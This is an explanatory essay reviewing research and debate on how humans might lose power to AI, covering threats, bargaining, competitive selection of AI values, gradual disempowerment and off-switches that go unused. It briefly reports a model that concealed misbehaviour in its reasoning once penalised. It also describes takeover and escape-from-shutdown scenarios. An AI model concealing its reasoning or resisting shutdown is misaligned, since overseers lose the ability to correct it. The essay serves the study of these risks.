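Christiano considers misaligned AI the most important of these, and reliable alignment would remove it. He thinks changing values have been the main failure in the past. For example, a sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make later generations share them. Changing values worry Christiano less, because he is inclined to trust future generations, much as he would want earlier ones to have trusted him.

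Threats are harder to dismiss. A blackmailer could kidnap a child to extort a trustee who loves the child and manages money for them, but would have little hold over a trustee who manages money for a museum. An AI that cares only about making paperclips could likewise threaten to release a plague, and the human side couldn't make the same threat in return because a plague wouldn't hurt the AI. But the AI would depend on power stations and chip factories, which people could threaten, so Christiano isn't sure which side is more fragile.

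In the most extreme example, the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority holds 99%, so if it refuses, its expected share is 99% times the chance that the threat is a bluff. It does better by giving in if it thinks the threat is more likely than not to be real. A reputation for never giving in would discourage threats, but an obedient AI can't promise never to give in, because its principal may get scared and tell it to.

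Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explains why even a peaceful agreement with AI could leave people worse off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. People might accept a very bad deal if the AI could make failed talks terrible for them.

Mohseni's model shows how much power people would need to avoid this. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of the world's resources to live as well as before. If the AI neither needs people nor cares about them, a deal that gives people more than a tenth is possible only if they could destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. As the AI becomes able to produce more, the same amount of damage destroys a smaller fraction of that potential output. People might still be able to threaten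 a large enough fraction if they had aligned AIs of their own, but probably not without them.

Manipulation can also be easier than attack. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what the owner wants, just as a fraudster doesn't need to break into a bank if he can persuade an old man over the phone to order a transfer. Christiano suggests that people could protect themselves by talking to others only under carefully controlled conditions, but he doubts they would accept this.

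AIs with simple, explicit goals might also find it easier to work together. Two of them could agree to pursue a fixed mixture of their goals sooner than 99 groups of people could agree on how to cooperate. Christiano suggests that people could divide their gains fairly, let members vote, or hold a lottery in which the winner controls everyone's resources. A lottery keeps each group's expected share the same, but few groups would willingly accept a 98 in 99 chance of ending up with nothing.

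### Obeying the client or winning for her

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, raised a different objection in the comments below Christiano's post. He sees a basic tension between deferring to users and competing well. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, especially if unaligned AIs are ready to exploit them.

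If the ten-year-old tells her trustee to sell the farm and buy ponies, he has to choose between obeying her and protecting her share of the valley. The law settles this by not giving her the right to instruct him. If adults gave up the right to instruct their AIs, they might keep more wealth but have less say over its use.

Christiano replied that users needn't give such detailed orders. A user could tell an AI to make money and ensure that she stays in control of the company and its profits, instead of telling it to start a car company. Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing described AIs with much narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of assuming narrow orders to argue that AI would be safe, and broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano said the narrow versions were only a stage in training, and that the AI people finally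 used would be much more capable.

The broad order solves part of the problem, since clients often tell a lawyer to win and leave the arguments to the lawyer. But the user still has to judge whether she remains in control. If the AI may use only plans that she understands, it can't copy a rival's plan that is too subtle for any human to understand. If it may use other plans, she has to rely on other AIs to assess them, and she could lose the company if those AIs share a mistake.

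Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to use as a starting point. He adds that a large majority of people could stop a minority from doing harm without copying its strategy. This is probably his best answer to threats and recklessness, but it requires the 99 groups to act together, which the original argument didn't.

### How a small difference in growth adds up

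People also want things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose the unaligned AI has 1% of all resources and uses all of it to gain influence, while people have 99% and use only a tenth of that, or 9.9%. The AI might then get about 9% of the influence rather than 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, and thinks the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could cost much of the future's value.

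A loss that recurs every year would be worse. Suppose people's wealth grows more slowly than the AI's by *g* a year, with growth compounding continuously. After *t* years, people have 99 × e^(−*gt*) times as much as the AI, so their lead is gone when

*t* = ln(99) / *g*

Since ln(99) is about 4.6, this takes about 460 years if *g* is one percentage point and 46 years if it is ten. Halfway through either period, people still hold about 91% of the total, so they might not be alarmed until quite late.

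People could create such a gap just by spending part of their income. Suppose both sides earn 5% a year, the AI reinvests everything, and people spend a fifth of what they earn. People's wealth then grows by 4% a year, so *g* is one percentage point. If AI speeds up the economy until both sides earn 50%, and people still spend a fifth, their wealth grows by 40% and *g* is ten points. In both cases, people's lead lasts until the AI's wealth has doubled about 33 times.

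But the result depends heavily on whether spending rises with income. If people kept spending the same amount as in the first year, however rich they became, their lead would fall only from 99:1 to about 79:1 and then stay there. This would be the kind of one-time loss Christiano expects. Similarly, if an heiress lives on a fixed allowance, her trustee can reinvest nearly everything once the fortune is large enough.

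People could also lose the lead and still grow richer. After 460 years of growth at 4% a year, they would be about a hundred million times richer than at the start. The economy might reach physical limits before then, which this simple model ignores.

It also leaves out theft, war, taxes and law enforcement. An AI that nobody can punish may tax or rob people, as in Thompson's model. If a tenth of the world's resources made the AI too strong to punish, people could lose most of their wealth long before the two sides were equal. But when *g* is one point, a yearly tax of just under 1% on the AI's wealth, paid out to people, would keep their share at 99% indefinitely. People could most easily impose this tax at the beginning, when the AI controls very little and the danger seems remote.

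### Values that only expand

In his talk, Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete in the very long run. He distinguished two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which both sides spend more than they would like and would prefer an agreement to stop, though they may fail to reach one. The second arises when one side's values give it an advantage, so it has no reason to agree to anything.

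His main example is an AI with what he called "locust-like" values, an insulting name he came to regret. Such an AI wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose it reaches a new galaxy and can burn all of it to reach the next one 1% sooner. An AI that wanted to build paperclips wouldn't want to lose so much material, so it might sign a treaty against burning galaxies. A locust-like AI wouldn't sign, because it wants to burn them.

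One reply is that patient agents can copy the locusts' strategy and act on their own values later. They could send out self-copying spacecraft as fast as possible, with instructions to start building happy communities only once no unclaimed galaxies remain within reach. The instructions would take up very little room. If they slowed each craft by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. The expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the spacecraft would run out of galaxies to claim before such a small delay could matter.

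A larger handicap could matter much sooner. Let *c* be the fraction of its growth rate that the human side gives up in order to keep its values. If the locusts start with 1% and their wealth doubles *m* times, the human side's lead falls from 99 to 99 × 2^(−*cm*):

| Growth given up (*c*) | Doublings until the lead is gone | Human share after 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 660 | 99% |
| 10% | 66 | 86% |
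| 20% | 33 | 28% |

Forty doublings is roughly a trillionfold increase. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use, so an economy that grew this much would need a noticeable part of one star's output. Beyond that, the speed of light would limit expansion, so steady doubling would have to stop. People could therefore accept losing 1% of their growth rate to keep their values, but losing 20% would be ruinous.

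The patient strategy doesn't require any agreement with the locusts, which is a large advantage. But it assumes that whoever claims a star first can defend it with few resources. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending, the patient side must keep putting resources into weapons for as long as there are locusts nearby, and the locusts lose nothing they value by building weapons too. The people on the patient side also have to agree to wait, and some of them may prefer to enjoy their galaxy now.

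The strategy also assumes that the spacecraft's distant descendants will still want what their builders wanted. Software can compare many copies of itself and correct errors far more reliably than genes can. But a perfectly copied instruction may have unexpected effects when a much more intelligent successor follows it. Careful agents would want to test each new design, while locusts could accept any successor that grew fast. This is some reason to expect competition to keep shaping values as well as deciding who gets to act on them. How strongly it shapes them depends on how much time and resources testing takes, which nobody knows.

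Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require people to restrain such competitors. For example, governments could forbid anyone to create an AI with locust-like values, or stop one from growing before it became dangerous. They would have to enforce this everywhere and for a very long time, and the same powers could support a tyranny or stop civilisation from changing at all. He concedes that his example is a little unfair, since he can choose the most competitive values imaginable for the locusts. He also thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because they would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and such intelligent beings might be conscious.

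### Values that competition might keep

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful, because human values came from competition. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. Once one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. Social animals that work together can defeat a stronger individual that fights alone. Millidge thinks that affection, curiosity, and anger at cheats survived because they helped our ancestors learn and cooperate, and that similar pressures might give AIs similar values.

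He expects this only if the agents have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, and remember who cheated. They must also lack the computing power to calculate the best move in every case, because that makes rules such as "don't steal" worth following. Superhuman AIs might be able to calculate exactly when stealing would benefit them. They might then cooperate all the time without valuing honesty.

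AIs might also read one another's internal states, which would make cheating difficult, or merge into a single agent, which would end the balance of power. Millidge doesn't think one strong AI would necessarily take over, because the strongest AI could still be weaker than all the others together. This argument assumes that the others notice the danger in time and can successfully defend themselves together. Unlike Carlsmith's restraints, an alliance of this kind needs no permanent world authority, since each member has its own reason to join.

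Millidge's argument has a serious gap, because equal power among AIs wouldn't make people their equals. Humans evolved to be kind and fair, but they show little of either to chickens. They treat children better, but natural selection favoured care for children in particular. AIs could have an honest and affectionate society whose customs didn't cover people. Millidge therefore recommends aligning as many AIs as possible from the start. Their values can differ, as long as they overlap in ways that are good for people. He also hopes that brain implants will let people take a fuller part in the AIs' society.

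### When kindness costs resources

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model how competition could favour AIs that help people. They call an AI aligned if it uses some of its resources to serve people, and self-directed if it uses all of them to copy itself. Serving people isn't enough to give a family of AIs an advantage, because if people become richer and build more computers, self-directed families can use those computers too.

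Aligned AIs gain an advantage if people help them more than other AIs. When many copies of a model fail at once, people may choose which ones to restore. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a failure happens every fifth year. In each year without a failure, the number of self-directed copies doubles and the number of aligned copies grows by half. After a failure, people restore every aligned copy but only 5% of the self-directed ones.

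Over five years, a fully self-directed family shrinks to 0.8 times its original size, because 2⁴ × 0.05 = 0.8. A fully aligned family grows to about 5.1 times its size. A family in which three-quarters of each generation is aligned grows slightly more, to about 5.3 times, because it combines fast growth with protection against failure. Competition would therefore favour mostly helpful AIs in this example, even if none of them cared about people.

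Now suppose AIs learn to repair themselves, so that half the self-directed copies survive a failure without human help. The wholly self-directed family then grows eightfold in five years, faster than any family with aligned members. Lo and Zhao find similar thresholds in their own model. Once AIs can restore themselves well enough, competition favours zero alignment, however accurately people choose which AIs to help. If people often restore the wrong AIs, competition may favour zero alignment even while AIs still depend on people. Competition can also favour some alignment, but too little for people to survive.

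People may also stop making the effort to tell helpful AIs from selfish ones, since everybody benefits from that work, including those who leave it to others. Harsher punishment for selfish AIs can make hiding their selfishness more worthwhile than helping. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in a model's written reasoning led the model to conceal the misbehaviour.

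Mohseni similarly concludes that if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, aligned variants last only while somebody reliably imposes losses on the variants that keep more. Monitors could do this, and so could developers who retire a bad model or customers who stop using it.

An aligned AI can also keep everything and be generous later, but this patient strategy avoids the problem much better for distant galaxies than for people who are alive now. People need food, land and medicine every year, and a trustee can't reinvest all the farm's income if nobody else is feeding the child.

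This might cost very little in a much richer economy. If the economy grew a thousandfold, people could live as they do today on a thousandth of its output. Small losses might then be enough to hold back the selfish variants and let the generous ones survive, but somebody would still have to impose those losses every time. Companies, pension funds and governments would probably hold most of the 99%, so much of this work would fall to them, and they would do it for people's sake only while they still answered to people.

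## Losing influence without any AI rebelling

Governments and companies answer to people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because people do nearly all the work. Governments lose tax revenue if workers starve, and companies lose output if their staff walk out. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this need for human workers without seizing power or disobeying orders, and that votes and purchases might then count for much less. They call this loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

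### Why being needed matters

Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting, and partly just by doing the work on which everything depends.
3. If AI does the work, people lose the second kind of influence and probably much of the first.
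4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AIs would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich from AI can pay lobbyists to weaken the rules on AI, and then grow faster.
6. If all these systems drift away from people together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

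The second claim is easy to overlook, because people have always been needed. In December 1955, the black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began to boycott the city's buses. Few of them could vote, but they made up about three-quarters of the passengers, and the bus company lost much of its income. It still took a Supreme Court ruling to end segregation on the buses a year later. But the boycott would not have hurt the company at all if it had earned its money from somebody else.

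Culture also depends on people, so ideas that stop people from raising families or earning a living tend to run out of followers. The Shakers, a Christian group who don't marry or have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have two or three. But AIs could keep writing songs, sermons and news in favour of such an idea however much it harmed the people who believed it.

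*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical post, accepts this point but notes that the audience would still be people, who don't want to die and can see when a fashion ruins those who follow it. Kulveit replied in the comments that culture largely determines what an audience wants. His example was anonymous accounts, run by people with hardly any money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks.

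*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline starts in culture, because people judge governments and companies by values they learn from it. It describes a loop in which distorted values lead to bad politics and then to bad regulation, and companies then adopt AI faster, which distorts values further. The paper's evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised political debate and shifted elections, but this is disputed. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in how polarised they were. Three months may be too short to show an effect on culture, so the experiment doesn't refute the paper, but nobody has yet shown how strong the loop is.

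### From taxed wages to ignored voters

King Charles I governed England without Parliament from 1629 to 1640, paying his bills with customs duties and old royal levies. When he needed money for a war against the Scots, he had to call Parliament again, and its members demanded far more than he wanted to give.

Modern governments need money from many more people. In rich countries, income taxes and social contributions, which fall mostly on wages, bring in about half of all tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a state could stop depending on its citizens for taxes, and then for security and for making and applying the law.

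Suppose a government collects 100 a year (the numbers here are invented), 60 of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If everybody refused to work for a year, it would lose 60% of its revenue. AI then raises total revenue to 400, but wages have almost disappeared and the taxes linked to them bring in only 8. The same strike would now cost the government 2% of its revenue. If the other 392 comes equally from ten AI companies, each pays about 39. One company moving abroad would then cost the government about five times as much as the whole population striking, so ministers would have good reason to put that company's demands ahead of the public's.

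The government could also afford to treat its citizens better than before. It could spend 100 on them, as much as it once had for everything, and still have 300 left. So the danger at this stage is that the government may not want to treat them well, even though it has the money to do so.

A government that wants to use force against its own people has always had to persuade many of them to take part. In August 1991, Soviet officials who had seized power in Moscow failed partly because elite soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AIs did the work of police and soldiers, they would refuse only if their builders had made them able to.

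The same could happen in law. People could end up keeping the right to amend laws that they can no longer understand, which Kolt calls legal disempowerment.

None of this abolishes elections, and a minister who ignores voters can still lose her seat. Showing that people would lose influence anyway seems to me the hardest step in the argument. Governments that lose elections leave partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers would otherwise stop cooperating. If AIs do those jobs and obey whoever is in office, a losing government might stay. If the AIs obey the constitution, it has to leave, and voters keep some power even though nobody needs their work. But every party might then promise whatever the ten companies want.

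Oil states are the closest existing test of what happens to people when the state doesn't need their work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by taxes on AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. This is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free health care and schooling and often a government job. But Saudis have never elected a national government. Their example suggests that people in this position can have a good income and still have very little influence.

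It is uncertain whether oil income makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a well-established democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. But it still taxes its workers heavily, so it can't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed them.

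The Gulf states also complicate the argument. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work and make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, but they have far fewer rights than citizens, whose work matters much less. Employers can easily replace foreign workers and have them sent home, so being needed gives these workers little influence.

### Children are needed later

The comparison with children is weak here. Children produce almost nothing, but every society needs them to grow up and take over. That need does little to protect a child at home, but it matters a great deal to officials who plan schools and hospitals.

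Kulveit and colleagues attribute mass schooling partly to states' need for capable workers and soldiers. British school meals had a similar origin. The army turned away many volunteers for the Boer War of 1899–1902 because they were too small or too ill to fight. In 1906 Parliament let local authorities feed hungry schoolchildren, and in 1907 it required schools to arrange medical inspections. Many people had already wanted to help poor children for the children's sake, but politicians came to support them because they feared a weak army.

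Some disabled children will never work or fight, and rich countries now spend a lot on them too. This is the best evidence that societies can look after people they don't need. But as late as 1970, American schools taught only about one in five disabled children. Congress gave them all a right to education in 1975, after their parents had sued school districts and campaigned for years. The children had needed the help of these parents, who were voters, workers and taxpayers.

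If AI made nearly everyone unnecessary, few people who were still needed would be left to campaign for the rest. People would have to rely on the remaining owners and officials, or on AIs that cared about them. We can't learn from childhood how that would go, because no society has ever had a generation of children it never expected to need.

### Living on property

People who earn no wages can still own property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AIs don't own property, all the income from their work goes to the humans who own them. People wouldn't need any skill to keep up, since a superhuman AI could invest for them. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax away more than half and give the money to people. To avoid permanent dependence on such payments, the post suggests that the state could give everybody some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend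 only the interest.

Kulveit replied that all of this makes people more dependent on the state. A worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, but somebody who lives on shares has nothing else to live on if the government stops protecting that property. A later parliament could repeal the law that gave everybody capital as easily as an earlier one passed it. The critic answered that property already depends entirely on the state, which is true of shares but not of a plumber's ability to mend pipes.

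In 1800 British landowners dominated Parliament and were mostly richer than anybody in trade. Cheap American grain pushed down their rents from the late 1870s, and the House of Lords lost its power to veto laws in 1911. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who uses these aristocrats as a warning because they had plenty of capital when industry began to grow, but other people understood the new businesses and made most of the money. An aligned AI investor would correct this particular mistake, so the warning is weaker if alignment is reliable.

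The same history can also be reassuring. Commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that people don't generally regret the aristocracy's decline, and asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. Many aristocrats did well in absolute terms. A duke in 1950 could have antibiotics, which didn't exist in 1850. The dukes of Westminster still own much of central London. Others had something the new rich wanted. The Duke of Marlborough married the railway heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt in 1895, and her fortune helped to restore his palace.

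Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two kinds of loss. People are incapacitated if they lose the power to get things they want, and disenfranchised if others play the key role in deciding the future. British aristocrats were largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Russian nobles suffered both after 1917, when they lost their land and many lost their lives. The outcome was good for the British aristocrats and terrible for the Russian nobles, depending on whether those who gained power respected their property.

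Barnett's impartial argument also depends on who gains. When British aristocrats lost power, shopkeepers and miners gained it, and their lives improved. If people lost power to AIs that had no experiences, nobody would benefit. If AIs can have lives that go well, the argument is harder to dismiss, though even then people needn't agree to lose out.

### Would aligned advisers raise the alarm?

In a world with reliable alignment, everyone who mattered could ask a superhuman adviser where things were heading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could then lose power. They would want truthful advice, so they would learn that their policies were about to make them irrelevant and change course. I think this is the strongest objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

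A warning isn't enough if nobody can prevent the harm alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a hundred companies gains 10 by replacing its last human managers. Each replacement also makes people a little less necessary, which costs the owners of all hundred companies 0.3 each. An owner who replaces her managers is better off by 9.7, whatever the others do. But if all of them do it, each gains 10 and loses 30, ending up worse off by 20. Even if her adviser explains all this to her, the adviser can still be right to recommend replacing the managers.

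A good adviser would also tell her to support a rule binding every company, since each owner would be 20 better off under it. So the disagreement is about whether people could agree on and enforce such rules. The critic thinks they could, because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can regulate companies.

The same post then raises some quite good objections to its own argument. Power might be spread over hundreds of executives, officials and shareholders, some of whom might hate each other too much to accept a deal that would help both sides. Rival countries would also still need an inspector they both trusted, since neither would want the other's AI to see how it had trained its own.

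People might also prefer not to hear the truth. A company that sells AI has little reason to offer a model that criticises the company, and many customers enjoy being told they are right. An intent-aligned AI will flatter a user who really wants flattery. The critic doubts that this would become a serious problem, since employees have strong reasons to want honest models for themselves and could use them internally.

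Kulveit also replies that critics must say whom the AIs are aligned to. His example is HM Revenue and Customs, which collects British taxes in the King's name. Centuries ago the monarch had a lot of say over such taxes and could spend the money, but the King now has almost no say. If a government's AIs were aligned to the state as an institution, ministers might end up in the King's position, signing whatever the AIs put in front of them. If the AIs were aligned to the president personally, he could rule as a dictator.

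The critic asks why ministers wouldn't notice this and change the AIs' instructions, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its citizens. Kulveit thinks the critic misunderstands how large organisations work. A leader often serves her organisation more than she directs it, because she would otherwise lose her job.

Kings are a doubtful precedent for a quiet loss of power. As another commenter pointed out, Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up power peacefully after seeing what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, rivals took power from kings, which is closer to an ordinary takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

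In a third possibility, everyone has an AI that represents her. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* wonders whether the doubt in the paper is that people would get such representatives or that having them would be enough. I find the second doubt more serious. A representative can negotiate well only if its client has something to offer or to refuse. A superhuman representative could make the most of a vote that counts or shares that a court will protect, but if its client has neither, it can only keep her informed about decisions that other people make.

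The two sides differ less than they seem to. The critic accepts that states might lose interest in citizens whose work has no value, and that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. But the critic doubts that these few would then lose power too, and guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Whether they lose it may matter a great deal to them, but everyone else would have lost their influence either way.

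### Off-switches that nobody uses

GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, describes eight ways in which people could lose their influence for good, even if they can switch AIs off. He assumes that builders can make even very powerful AIs shut down on request, and that the AIs at least roughly do what their principals want.

Some ways of losing influence involve no change in the AIs. Suppose AI runs a country's hospitals, power grid and food deliveries, and nobody remembers how to run them without it. People could still turn the AI off, but doing so would kill thousands. Companies that profit from the arrangement would also lobby against any expensive plan to build a backup.

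Competition can also make an off switch useless. Imagine two shipping companies with identical AIs. The directors of one switch theirs off for a day each month to check what it has been doing, which costs the company about 3% of its income. If its profit margin is 2%, it goes bankrupt, and the company that never checks takes over its routes. A law that made both companies stop for the same day would solve this, but operators of ships registered in other countries might ignore it. GideonF compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each principal would like all the others to use their switches while his own AI keeps running and wins.

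People may also give up the off switch on purpose. They may come to believe that switching off an AI is like killing it, or that AIs would govern better. A director may give up the switch for fear that a hacker or a rival on the board will use it at the wrong moment. Parliaments might give AIs a legal right not to be switched off, and even put it in the constitution. AIs could also influence the culture in which people make these decisions. In other cases the switch still works, but only a handful of people control it, so everyone else is powerless.

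One of the eight ways is that builders eventually produce an AI that seeks power for itself, and reliable alignment would rule that out. The others are possibilities to which GideonF assigns no probabilities, and he presents them as an early summary and wants criticism of it. But they show that an AI's willingness to stop is of little use if nobody is willing or able to tell it to stop.

### Control over outcomes without control over AI

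Losing day-to-day control may not matter if people still get what they want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes the paper it responds to for treating every decision people hand to AI as a loss. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake for them not to let well-aligned AIs decide. People may come to see human decision-making as dangerous, it suggests, like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

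In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell good delegation from bad. They define control as the ability to set goals that are achievable but not certain to come about anyway, and then reliably achieve them, whereas most writers think of it as power over the AI. A farmer who controls his fields but can't cook will go hungry despite a great harvest, so he doesn't control whether he eats. People might also control what matters to them without directly controlling any AI.

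They list four things this requires. Take a town that wants clean drinking water and leaves the waterworks to an AI:

- The town can choose its goal and change it later, for instance if residents decide they want less chlorine.
- Something measures the water, decides what to do and acts, over and over again.
- The waterworks can cope with whatever may go wrong, such as a drought, a burst pipe or a chemical spill.
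- The parts don't work against each other. If another AI irrigates farms from the same river, the two need compatible goals.

The residents don't have to understand the pumps or approve each repair. But the first requirement isn't met if the AI would supply exactly the same water whatever they said. They would then have no control over the water, even if it was good. Control can also differ from person to person, since the mayor may be able to change the goal when the residents can't.

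Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without AI gaining any. If the waterworks AI broke down and nobody else could run the pumps, the town would lose control of its water, but no AI would have gained power.

On this account, the critic is right that delegation can increase people's control, and Kulveit and colleagues are right that people can lose control while every AI behaves well. Which of these happens depends on whether people can still change their minds about delegating. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment in their sense, because people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent once people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence.

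The ten-year-old in the critic's comparison can decide for herself at eighteen, but people who handed decisions to AI because it was wiser would have no set date for taking them back unless they included one in the arrangement.

### Waiting until the problem appears

Gradual disempowerment should by definition be slow, whereas a takeover might give people no time to react. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore suggests leaving most work on the problem until later, when people will understand it better and can use powerful AI to help solve it.

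People's bargaining power falls as evidence of trouble grows. In the invented tax example, a general strike costs the government 60% of its revenue before AI takes over the work and 2% afterwards. Citizens who strike when they first expect trouble have great leverage, but they will struggle to persuade others that the trouble is real, and the strike may be pointless by the time everybody agrees.

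Britain's hand-loom weavers had a similar experience. There were about 240,000 of them in the 1820s, when power looms began to take their work. They saw what was happening and repeatedly asked Parliament for a minimum wage, but Parliament refused. Within a few decades, few hand-loom weavers were left. Factory workers did better. Employers needed them, and many of the men won the vote in 1867.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could similarly lead to protests, new political parties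 and bans long before AI had made anyone unnecessary.

Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 after decades of protest, although they still worked. This shows that people can give up a useful technology, at least when their rivals gain little military or economic advantage from keeping it. With AI, that advantage might be very large. Expecting a powerful technology can make people hurry to build it as well as resist it. Jedlička discusses the Manhattan Project, whose success led governments to spend far more on science with military uses.

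His criticism weakens the claim that current trends naturally lead to disempowerment. It doesn't show that opposition would succeed, but it gives people worried about the problem a reason to act early, while employers and governments still need them.

### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human influence directly. They suggest measuring, among other things, how much of the economy people account for, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how large a part AI plays in making and applying laws. These figures would show how much people had delegated, but not whether they could still change the result, which is what people in the town with the waterworks needed to know.

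In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes to American policy with what people on different incomes wanted. Rich people and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens seemed to have little or none. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agree on most issues, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Either way, people didn't have full control before AI arrived, so a fair test would measure whether they lose more of it as AI spreads. Researchers could repeat the comparison every few years to see whether governments that rely less on taxes on wages respond less to voters.

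*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment on a much smaller scale, in people's real use of language models. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. If these teams win work because they are faster, but their output reflects their members' values less well, a growing share of important work will fit human values badly. Researchers could test this too, by asking members of successful teams whether they stand by what the team produced and comparing their answers with those of people who worked without AI.

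Several of the other disagreements are also about facts. We could test the models companies sell to learn whether they are selling honest advisers, and watch rival states to learn whether they can agree on limits and keep to them. Hospitals and waterworks could practise running without AI for a day to find out how long they could manage. The evidence on all of this is thin so far, and more may arrive late.

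But Barnett and Kulveit can't settle by measurement whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad. Suppose that in a hundred years people are healthy, rich and fond of the AIs around them, but what they want has no effect on what happens. Barnett might count this as progress if the AIs' lives also went well, while Kulveit and colleagues would call it a catastrophe even if nobody living in it complained.

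## Being safe but permanently dependent

Suppose people live among superhuman AIs in good health and comfort, the AIs make nearly all the important decisions, and nobody expects this to change. A six-year-old lives much like this, and few people think her parents wrong her by deciding where she lives. It is harder to say whether anything is wrong when the person is forty and will depend on others for the rest of her life.

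### Power that is meant to end

In the seventeenth century, Robert Filmer defended absolute monarchy by arguing that kings had inherited the authority of the first father, Adam. John Locke replied in *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that parents have power over a child only because they have a duty to care for him until he can reason for himself. He compared this power to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. Under English law it ended when the child turned 21, and after that father and son were equally free.

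Locke accepted that some people are wiser or better than others and may deserve more respect, but he denied that this gives them a right to rule. He thought a person qualifies for freedom if she understands the law well enough to live within it, even if others understand it better. An ordinary adult meets this standard. Having a cleverer AI doesn't mean she needs a guardian, any more than having an accountant who is better at arithmetic does. So the reason that justifies a mother's power over her child doesn't justify an AI's power over adults.

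However, Locke made an exception for people who never reach this level of understanding and so stay under the government of others for life. He also held that nobody can be under a law he cannot know, which is why young children are not yet free. If AIs wrote laws that no human could understand, adults would be in the same position as young children, even though they would be no less intelligent than before.

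In 1840 the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a mild government whose power never ends. It would keep its citizens safe, foresee their needs, manage their main affairs and arrange their pleasures. He thought its authority would resemble a father's if it prepared people for adulthood, but it would try to keep them in "perpetual childhood". Citizens could still vote, but he doubted that people who had given up running their own lives would choose their leaders well.

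Tocqueville's doubt is about how long dependence affects people's judgement, and researchers can study that effect. Some philosophers object to the dependence itself, even if it does no other harm.

### A kind master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes this objection to superhuman AI, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination. The argument goes roughly as follows:

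1. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.
2. Interference is arbitrary if the people it affects can't effectively contest it when it goes against their interests as they see them.
3. Anyone who lives under domination is unfree, even if the stronger party never interferes.
4. A friendly superhuman AI could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted, and they couldn't stop it.
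5. Therefore people would be unfree under a friendly superhuman AI.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who expects research to produce such an AI has a strong reason to want the research stopped.

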